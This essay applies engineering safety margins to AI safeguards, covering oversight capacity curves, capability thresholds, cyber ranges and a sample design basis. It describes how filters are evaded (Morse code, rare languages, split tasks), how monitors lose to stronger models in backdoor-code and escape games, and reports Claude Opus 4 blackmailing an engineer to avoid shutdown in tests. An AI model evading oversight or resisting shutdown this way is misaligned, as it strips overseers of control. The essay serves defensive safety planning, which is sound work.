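# Sizing AI safety measures for capability growth their designers did not anticipate

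## What it means for a safety measure to have a margin

A safety measure is anything meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, having people or programs check its work, filters, sealed test environments, and limits on who may use it. Designers build a measure with some level of capability in mind, either the model's or its users'. Models often pass that level sooner than the designers expected, and a measure that worked last year can then fail even though nobody has changed it. Sizing a measure for growth means deciding in advance how much stronger to make it than today's models require, and working out when that extra strength will run out. Engineers have calculated margins of this kind since the nineteenth century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

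Suppose a software company has a strong AI model write its code. The model produces far more than the staff can read, so the company has an older, weaker model read every change and flag anything that looks like a deliberate flaw. To test this checker, engineers plant flaws of their own, and it catches nearly all of them. Six months later, the company replaces the code-writing model with a better one but leaves the checker unchanged. The new model's programs are longer and more intricate, with more places to hide a flaw, and the earlier test result applies to a model the company no longer uses.

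Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to evaluate the output of AI models as they grow more capable. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on protecting people from persuasion by AI, describes the problem as especially acute where the AI outperforms its evaluator. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap between model and overseer widens. They propose using AI for oversight, so that oversight improves along with the models. That may well be right, but building and testing a better checker takes time, and until one is ready the company depends on whatever margin the old one had.

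### Load, capacity and margin

Suppose a wooden beam across a ditch can carry 6 tonnes, and the heaviest cart its builder expects weighs 2 tonnes. The load is what the structure has to withstand, here 2 tonnes. The capacity is the greatest load at which it still works, here 6 tonnes. The margin is the gap between the two, which can be stated as a ratio or a difference. The ratio of capacity to expected load is called the safety factor, and here it is 3. The difference is 4 tonnes, and this is what structural engineers typically mean by a safety margin, according to the academic publisher Taylor & Francis.

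In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) makes the same distinction between multiplying and adding. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice, whereas air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. He also mentions that engineers sometimes compare a structure's estimated design life with its actual service life, which expresses the margin as time. When the load keeps growing, time is often the most useful form, because the builder needs to know how long there is to act.

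The builder should also write down the design basis, which is the loads and conditions the beam is meant for: single carts of up to 2 tonnes, dry timber, nothing parked on it. This record matters most years later, when the builder has gone and somebody wants to drive a lorry across. Shah and colleagues offer something close to a design basis for AI. They consider systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and set aside the novel risks of superintelligence. They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" and leave anything more powerful for later. They explicitly assume that general capability will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort rise gradually, and the design basis no longer holds if it does.

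AI researchers have begun to use similar terms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when AI takes over the work of AI research, defines oversight demand as how much oversight the research needs, oversight capacity as the ability to provide it, and the oversight gap as demand minus the oversight actually achieved. The beam comparison misses the difference between capacity and achieved oversight. A beam's strength is always available, but a company can have the reviewers and monitoring tools and still skip the review to save money or out of negligence. A margin calculated from capacity is therefore an upper limit on the protection in place.

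Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison as an equation:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G is C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand and restrain them. The margin is the same difference with the sign reversed, C_control − C_AI. A widening gap does not by itself show that the safeguards are inadequate, because they may have started with a large margin, and a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along. Knowing how fast models improve is therefore of little use without knowing how much capability the safety measure can withstand.

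### What a margin is there to cover

The beam's spare strength serves several purposes. One is to allow for variation in known quantities, such as the strength of planks cut from the same wood and the weight of carts. With enough records, an engineer can describe this variation by probabilities. Hansson puts two of the standard reasons for a safety factor in this category, loads higher than foreseen and material worse than foreseen. But records of extreme cases are sparse. Two probability curves may agree about ordinary planks and differ enormously about the rare, very weak one, and engineers often have too little data to tell which curve is right. They then use a plain safety factor, even where they would in theory prefer to calculate the probabilities.

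A separate part of the margin should cover ignorance of how the system works. It should account for Hansson's remaining reasons, which are imperfect theories of failure, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. Probabilities help little here, because it is hard to see how a calculation could allow for the chance that it is itself wrong. This part of the margin ought to be large for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe the most advanced systems as complex, rapidly changing and lacking a standard design, and add that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of them.

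The carts may also get heavier every year. Hansson's list, which he takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics, has no separate entry for growth. The closest is "higher loads than those foreseen", but he treats it as a matter of variability. Growth is different because the typical load itself keeps rising, so a margin that is ample today will eventually be too small.

*Design margins in industrial practice* (Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, 2020), based on work with a truck manufacturer between 2013 and 2018, divides a margin into two parts. The buffer guards against uncertainty, and the excess is surplus that the company can use to meet new requirements without redesigning the part. When a test removes some uncertainty, part of the buffer becomes excess. The researchers also found that teams in the company added margins under different names without disclosing how much they had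 added or why, so two teams could easily both allow for the same thing.

With AI, the opposite mistake of counting a single margin twice seems more dangerous. Suppose the carts double in weight every year. With a safety factor of 3, the beam reaches its limit after about 19 months. But if the builder wanted a factor of 2 to cover scatter and ignorance, only a factor of 1.5 is left for growth, and the carts use that up in 7 months. For the following year, everyone still crosses the beam without incident while the reserve against weak timber and bad theory steadily disappears.

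Buhl and colleagues show how a developer might keep the growth allowance separate. They define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and it has to specify the conditions under which it is valid. Their sample case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). It also allows for additional training, which they put at over 10 percent of the computation used in the model's initial training. Once the model has passed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The sample case therefore has the two things a growth margin needs, a stated size and a point at which it ends. Buhl and colleagues present it as a sketch and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

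### The measures and what loads them

Alignment training changes the model itself so that it behaves as its developers intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main method is to train a model to produce outputs that human raters mark as good. The load on this measure is the model's ability at tasks whose results the raters cannot judge, because a wrong answer can earn a high mark if it is hard enough to check.

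Oversight means that people, or other models, review what a model does and step in when something looks wrong. The load on oversight grows when reviewers cannot follow the work, and also when there is more work to review. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, all of which need review.

Filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The load on them is skill at disguising requests, and it comes largely from users. The *International AI Safety Report* gives examples such as using Morse code, using languages that are rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The same tricks also strain the training that teaches a model to refuse.

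Containment, or sandboxing, restricts what a model can act on, for instance by keeping it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. The load on it is the model's skill at finding holes in the software that encloses it. Access limits control who may use a model and who can get its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They have to withstand impostors and thieves, some of whom will use AI. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up this measure, because nobody can recall the copies.

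Evaluators cannot measure a model's capability directly, so they use proxies. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure, most recently in a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

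Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, a developer who adopts it and uses as much computation as before doubles its effective compute.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before its later training, predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse figures that OpenAI obtained this way, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science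 problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore put quite different loads on a checker or a sandbox.

All three are proxies, and finding a better one would not be enough to solve the problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Sienicki and Sienicki say much the same of both sides of their equation. So a safety factor of 3, which has a clear meaning for a beam, has none for an AI system until somebody names the measure. One time horizon can be divided by another because both are in hours, but only tests of a particular checker can show whether going from one hour to two strains it as much as going from ten to twenty.

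### How AI differs from a beam

People who want to misuse a model look for weak points in its safety measures, and a capable enough model with aims of its own might too. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by whether there is such an adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Where there is no adversary and the system merely makes mistakes, they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce the risk drastically. The beam is therefore a good guide to mistakes but a poor one to misuse and misalignment, because a load does not search for weak points. Against an adversary, a measure's capacity is set by the easiest route around it, and its average strength matters little. That capacity can drop suddenly when someone discovers a new route. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers train models against known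 attacks while attackers look for new ones.

Engineers stack barriers so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which surrounds a copper canister with clay and buries both deep in rock. Each barrier should hold if the one before it fails. AI safety has adopted the idea. *Safe Design Principles*, part of an AI safety textbook, lists redundancy and defence in depth, but not a safety factor, among the key features of a safe system. If failures are independent, two barriers that each fail once in a hundred times will fail together once in ten thousand. But one new model can raise the load on every measure at once, so the failures may not be independent. The successor in the software company may write code that the checker cannot follow, find a hole in its sandbox and help a user word a request that slips past the filter. If the company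 sized all these measures for the previous model, the new one reduces all their margins together.

The load can rise without a new model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the discovery of capabilities after release as one reason traditional safety arguments do not suffice for AI. Capacity can change too. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies which automate their research may employ fewer researchers, and that those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to spot errors. Oversight would then weaken as the demand for it grows. But automation could also free people for oversight and give them better tools, and Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effect will be larger.

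AI also has little history of failure to learn from. Hansson dates the first recorded use of the term "safety factor" to 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler was recommending a factor of 2 for tension. For most of history, according to *Factors of safety* (2025), an essay on engineering practice, engineers based such numbers on experience. Writers of building codes are tempted to trim a factor after years of success, until a collapse such as that of the Tacoma Narrows bridge reminds them of ways to fail that they had not considered. AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up a comparable record for any one of them. They also could not use this method for the worst harms. Shah and colleagues argue that developers must decide how to prevent severe harms before they happen, and must prepare before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would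 cause them.

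## Stating the capability a measure must withstand

In 1900 the engineers of the Quebec Bridge, a railway bridge across the St Lawrence River, lengthened its main span from 1,600 feet to 1,800. A longer span needs more steel, and the bridge has to support that weight as well as the trains, but the designers kept using a weight estimate that was too low for the longer bridge. In 1906 the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, learned how far the real weight exceeded the estimate. By then the works had made much of the steel and crews had put up part of it. Cooper estimated that the stresses would rise by 7 to 10 percent, decided that the safety margin was enough to cover this, and let the work continue. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished southern half fell into the river and killed 75 workers.

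The collapse began in two compression members near the pier, where the latticework holding the plates together was too weak. But the Royal Commission that investigated judged the weight error serious enough to condemn the bridge by itself. Even with sound members, the stresses in the finished bridge would have been well above what the specification allowed.

The designers had a figure for the load, but no rule required anyone who changed the span to recalculate the weight. A design basis for an AI safety measure needs a similar rule. It should state the greatest load the measure must withstand, the test that measures this load, the conditions under which the figure holds, and the changes that invalidate it.

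### What developers write down now

Many developers already publish part of a design basis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires more of companies that sign it. They must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability before they need them, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). They must also set a security goal that names the attackers their security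 should stop, including insiders.

Capability thresholds are often worded too loosely to design against. Anterola and colleagues compare what three companies say about cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. A model could meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's, because only Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its policy that the exact cyber threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

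An engineer building a filter cannot derive a number from any of this. Suppose the filter's builders take "reasonably hardened" to mean a small firm's network, while the model's testers take it to mean a bank's. The testers will then report that the model is below the threshold when it is already stronger than the builders assumed, and neither team will notice. Outsiders are no better placed to catch the mistake, since companies often rely on private tests.

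### Training computation and pretraining loss

Regulators have mostly stated the capability a measure must withstand as an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's extra duties for risky models begin at 10^25 operations. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. This approach is attractive because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computation it will use, and can report the amount without testing anything.

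In July 2025 the EU's threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers. The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, has worked less well. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that pushed the frontier forward. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the total includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there points out that "most" means the largest models may have used more. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two figures may describe different models, but people outside the companies have plainly been guessing.

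Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and says the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Sacks objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers.

Lowering the training-compute threshold only postpones the problem. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year. In two years, a model trained with 10^26 operations would match one that needs 9 × 10^26 today. The written threshold would be the same, but the effective compute it represents would have grown ninefold. Something similar happened with the Quebec Bridge, which was lengthened without an update to its calculated weight. Training computation is a reasonable way to decide which developers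 must file a safety plan, but a poor measure of the capability the plan must withstand.

Pretraining loss does register better algorithms, because it measures what the training achieved. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It has also held up while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes, and on OpenAI's data it has fallen much faster since early 2026. Yet models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in what they can do. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

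| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not reflect. GPT-4.5 has the best loss in the table but scores below o3.

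Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A safety measure needs the upper bound. If a company had tested its checker on GPT-4o and recorded it as adequate for any model with a loss of 0.90 or higher, it could then have switched to o3, which is 22 points stronger on the index, without breaking its own rule.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and in its own units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset. They worry more about cheating, which becomes tempting once a limit depends on the loss. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would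 spot that trick immediately, but a company might instead change how its software splits text into pieces, or train for something other than predicting the next piece, and it might then be unclear what counts as cheating.

### Capability indices and time horizons

The index in Kaplan's comparison is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Lewis gives the equation behind it:

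score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it, so their capabilities differ by 3 units. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate each model's C from the scores.

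An index of this kind does capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but a model's score depends on whose index is used. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ones. Epoch has also changed its own scale, so GPT-5, which first scored 2.7, now scores 150. A design basis of "up to 155" therefore has to name the index and its version, and the company has to keep that version running for as long as the design basis applies.

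Time horizons are easier to picture because they are measured in hours, but those hours are how long people took to do the same tasks. Lewis points out that a two-hour task might take more skilled people one hour and less skilled people four, so this measure too needs a fixed set of tasks and timings.

### Lewis's objection and the fourfold margin

Lewis's argument against assuming equal steps applies to all these measures. Judging a model's capability from a test score relies on two links, one between the score and what the test measures, and another between that and what people care about. If both links are reasonably good, a higher score probably means a better model, but comparing the sizes of two improvements requires both links to be almost exact.

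The capability index, loss and effective compute do not show how many times more capable one model is than another. The distances between models on the capability index depend on an S-shaped curve that researchers chose by convention. A nearly straight line fits the benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. Loss resembles human reaction time, which goes with intelligence to some extent, but reacting twice as fast does not mean being twice as clever. Effective compute supports ratios, but only of computation, so a model with ten times as much is not necessarily ten times as capable.

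Lewis finds that each additional 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The same results therefore show a steady climb when plotted as scores and an explosive one when plotted as hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, that single upgrade would have added more than all earlier progress in AI combined.

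Suppose a company claims a fourfold margin for its checker because the checker works on code from models with a time horizon of up to 48 hours, and the company's present model has a time horizon of 12 hours. By Lewis's rule of thumb, this gap is two doublings, or about 12 percentage points on the test. On a capability index, the ratio would be meaningless because the index has no true zero. If the present model scores 150 and the checker's limit is 160, the ratio is 1.07, but subtracting 140 from every score changes the ratio to 2 while leaving the differences between scores the same. The fourfold margin is therefore correct in hours, but it doesn't measure how much harder the checker's job can get before it fails.

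Even if capability scores don't rise in equal steps, they still rank the models, and a ranking is enough for much of the work. A design basis can set its maximum as a level on a named test, and designers can check whether the next model exceeds it. If the doubling time is known and stays constant, they can also convert two doublings into a date, because months are equal units. But they can't compare one measure's ratio with another's and conclude that the filter has more margin than the sandbox.

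Lewis does not think the position is hopeless, and suggests breaking broad questions into specific ones and arguing about each in its own units. That advice suits safety measures well. Lewis is writing about capability in general, but a filter or sandbox only has to withstand particular skills, which engineers can test more directly.

### Testing the skill that matters

For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. For hacking, the nearest equivalent is a cyber range, a mock network that a model can attack freely. Anterola and colleagues rely on results from a range where breaking through a simulated company's defences takes 32 steps. They consider it the best public stand-in for the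 abilities that AI companies' cyber thresholds describe, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

An attack can be treated as a chain in which every step must work, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 19 percent of the time. If the rate per step rises to 98 percent, which would look like a small improvement on most charts, the whole attack succeeds 52 percent of the time. A sandbox designer who writes down the success rate per step will badly underestimate how fast the load is growing, so the design basis should state how far the model gets through the whole attack.

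Anterola and colleagues would go a step further and express misuse thresholds as expected harm, which they calculate for each route of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. For cyberattacks the harm can be in dollars, which escape Lewis's objection because every dollar is the same size. The difficulty is in finding the numbers. The estimate they use for the world's yearly losses from cybercrime is 500 billion dollars, with a 90 percent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion, and they describe their own settings as illustrative. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. For now, expected harm seems more useful for deciding which loads deserve attention than for sizing a filter.

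### Loads that do not come from a single model's ability

The equation accounts for the number of attempts, which tests of ability miss. If AI doubles the number of attempts and the success rate stays the same, expected harm doubles, even though no model has become better at hacking. The number of attempts matters for safety measures too. If a trick has a 1 percent chance of getting past a filter on each try, someone who can pay for a hundred independent tries has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Computation spent on using a model can therefore raise the load, just as computation spent on training it can, and a design basis that states no limit on attempts omits part of the load.

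Tools and access matter for the same reason. A model that can only answer questions puts almost no load on a sandbox, while the same model with a command line and passwords may put a heavy load on it. The EU's Code requires companies to consider what a model has access to, as well as its capabilities and tendencies. Anterola and colleagues account for how a company releases a model by multiplying the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's public interface and lower where the developer vets users. It can be higher for published weights, since people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. A company that opens a model to the public after limiting it to vetted customers therefore increases the load on its filter, even if the model stays the same.

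The Code, however, leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research. This is a serious gap because companies most need oversight and containment for those models.

Teams of agents are harder to allow for. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues used software development and consulting tasks to study why several AI agents working together can behave less safely than one working alone. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but making one agent the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

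A company that tests its alignment training on single agents and then deploys teams of agents may have a smaller safety margin than its tests showed, even if the model is the same. The agents' organisation may matter as well as their number, so a design basis should state both, and the company should test the arrangement it plans to deploy.

### A model design basis

The table below gives a design basis for three measures at an imaginary AI company. Every figure is invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

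| | Misuse filter | Oversight by a weaker model | Test sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load** | Users' skill and persistence in disguising harmful requests | Difficulty and volume of the code the checker reads | The model's skill at finding and combining software flaws |
| **Measure** | Hours that hired attackers need to get a complete harmful answer | Share of planted flaws caught, with the time horizon of the model that wrote the code | Steps completed on a 32-step cyber range |
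| **Assumed maximum** | Five skilled people working 200 hours in total, with any AI model on public sale at the test date | Time horizon of 48 hours; 2,000 code changes a day | 16 steps, as the best of 100 attempts |
| **Conditions** | Access only through the company's own service; weights unpublished | One agent, or a team of up to ten organised as in the test | No internet connection and no passwords inside; staff check both before each run |
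| **Expiry** | Six months after the test, or when a stronger public model appears | Four months after the test, or when the company changes the code-writing model or its tools | Three months after the test, or when anyone reports a serious flaw in the sandbox software |

The filter's maximum is stated in terms of people because they make most of the attacks on it. It also covers the AI models those people can buy, including competitors' models, so another company's release can shrink the filter's margin. Hours are an imperfect measure of an attack's strength because one clever attacker may find in an afternoon a flaw that five others missed in a month. The company should therefore hire a new team for each test.

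The company can calculate the expiry date for oversight from the present model's time horizon and the doubling time. If these are 12 hours and four months, models will reach the 48-hour maximum in eight months. An expiry date at four months leaves one doubling in reserve in case growth is faster than expected. To justify the 48-hour maximum, the company must also have tested the checker on work as hard as a 48-hour model would produce.

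The sandbox gets the shortest period because the discovery of a single software flaw can suddenly eliminate its capacity. The cyber range is an imperfect stand-in for the sandbox because breaking into a company's network and breaking out of a sandbox require overlapping but different skills. Engineers should also let the model attack a copy of the sandbox and record the result beside the range score.

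Each entry also needs a named person who must repeat the test when a condition changes, and a consequence the company has agreed in advance. Cooper received the corrected weight at Quebec more than a year before the collapse. But he was free to decide at that point whether the bridge could bear it, and the half-built steelwork and anxious client gave him reasons to say yes. A company with a new model ready for release will be under similar pressure. The safest rule is probably to count an expired measure as no protection until somebody has tested it again.

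## Measuring how much margin a measure has now

Engineers sometimes proof-load a new bridge by parking loaded lorries on it and measuring how far it bends. The load is heavier than they expect in ordinary use, and if the bridge holds, its capacity is at least that great. To find the capacity itself, they would have to increase the load until something broke, which they may do to a sample beam but not to the bridge.

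Suppose a farmer has a wooden beam that can carry 6 tonnes, but doesn't know its limit. The farmer drives a 2-tonne cart across it and the beam holds, so its safety factor for 2-tonne carts is at least 1. But a beam that would snap at 2.1 tonnes would have passed the same test. If the farmer loads the cart to 4 tonnes and the beam still holds, the safety factor for 2-tonne carts is at least 2. A company whose checker catches nearly all the flaws that engineers plant in today's code has only done the equivalent of the 2-tonne test. It knows that the checker works now, but not how much better the code-writing model can get before the checker fails.

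A beam tested to failure is ruined, but a filter that lets a harmful answer through in a test is undamaged, and the copy the company deploys is identical to the one it tested. Testing a measure against more capable models is harder, because those models may not exist yet. Engineers can instead weaken the measure, for example by having an older checker read the present model's code. They can also strengthen the attack by working with the model to plant flaws that neither could have devised alone, or by studying how the checker works before they start. A company with a stronger, unreleased model can also use it to test the measures around its public ones.

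These tests must themselves be safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems has included cyberattacks on real people and systems. A sandbox therefore needs a second barrier around it during a proof-load test. Tests also become less informative with reuse. Once the developers know which flaws the checker missed, they will train it to catch those, and it may then pass the same test without being any better at finding new ones.

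### A capacity curve for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well language models of different strengths oversee one another. They set up four games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker, and had models of many strengths play both parts. They then rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use, giving each model one rating as a guard and another as an attacker. The chance that the guard wins is

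p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_attacker − E_guard) / 400))

where E is a player's rating in that game. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11, or about 9 percent.

To see how these ratings depend on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared them with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Their theory is that a model's skill at a game stays very low until its general ability reaches some level, then rises in a straight line until a higher level, where it stops improving. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, the slope of the line is important because it shows how much skill each extra point of general ability adds.

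The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the attacker's general rating is 400 points above the first guard's.

| Game | The guard's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly against them | Improves both sides, guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads an argument between two models and picks the correct side | Improves judges, hardly changes debaters | 51.7% |
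| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a deliberate hidden fault in a program | Improves attackers much more than guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Improves guards, hardly changes attackers | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate does little better than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. The figures for the other three games are much lower but still better than chance, because guards who play at random hardly ever win.

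These estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply, as they do for the steps of an attack. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of checks that gives the best overall chance of success, and the table shows the rates for that number. They found that the rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

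A company can plot such results as a capacity curve, with the gap in ability on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. It chooses the lowest success rate it will accept and finds the widest gap at which the overseer still achieves it. That gap is the capacity, and the margin is the capacity minus the present gap. If the company requires a 95 percent success rate, the capacity of all four kinds of oversight is well below 400 points.

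Testing a measure only at today's load does not show how quickly its margin will run out. Suppose a checker and a code-writing model have the same general rating, and the checker wins 91 percent of the time. If the writer's skill at hiding flaws rises one point for each point of general rating, the checker's success rate falls to 76 percent when the writer is 200 points ahead and to 50 percent when it is 400 ahead. If that skill rises two points for each point of general rating, the checker's success rate falls to 50 percent when the writer is only 200 points ahead. A test at today's load would give 91 percent in both cases.

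The slopes also matter to a company that upgrades its checker every time it upgrades the writer. Suppose both models gain 200 general points, which adds 200 points to the writer's skill at hiding flaws but only 50 to the checker's skill at finding them. The checker's success rate drops from 91 to 81 percent, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed. The Backdoor Code results suggest that code review may behave this way, so a company should repeat the test after upgrading both models, even if the gap in general ability looks the same.

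The 2025 numbers are a poor basis for sizing safety measures. Engels and colleagues played only single rounds and calculated the results of nested oversight from the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest guards, so a 10 percent success rate for guards requires extending the lines well beyond the observations. Strong attackers also did better because more of their faults worked, and those working faults were no better hidden than the ones weaker models wrote. This advantage should shrink once nearly every attempt works, and the straight line would then overstate the danger. On the other hand, the programs were short and the faults often obvious to people, so real code could be much harder to check. The models were also deceiving only because they were instructed to, and they were far weaker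 than those of late 2026.

The method is more valuable than the numbers, and others are adopting it. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitors among the organisation's aims. A company could plot a curve for its own checker by testing it on code from several generations of models.

It would then have to decide what success rate is good enough, and the answer depends on how often the measure has to work. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a case where oversight repeats at regular intervals and a single failure is permanent. If p is the chance of failure each time and τ is the interval, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after

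t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If a new model arrives every four months and oversight has a 10 percent chance of failing on each one, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 percent after about 26 months. With a 1 percent chance of failure per model, that takes 23 years. This is a pessimistic case because it treats a single failure as permanent, and most failures of oversight are not, but it shows why a checker that succeeds nine times in ten might be inadequate.

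### How far alignment training carries over

Greater demands on alignment training often come from unfamiliar situations. Developers can train a model on only a small part of what it will encounter, so how much the training can handle depends on how far good behaviour extends beyond those examples, and nobody has a unit for measuring that.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI model acts on somebody's behalf. In an earlier study, models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in such dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

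A perfect score could mean that the model now behaves well in general or that it has learned this one test. Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training on older Claude models to find out which. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. They also trained a model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the AI itself has to act in the test and only gives advice in the training examples. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

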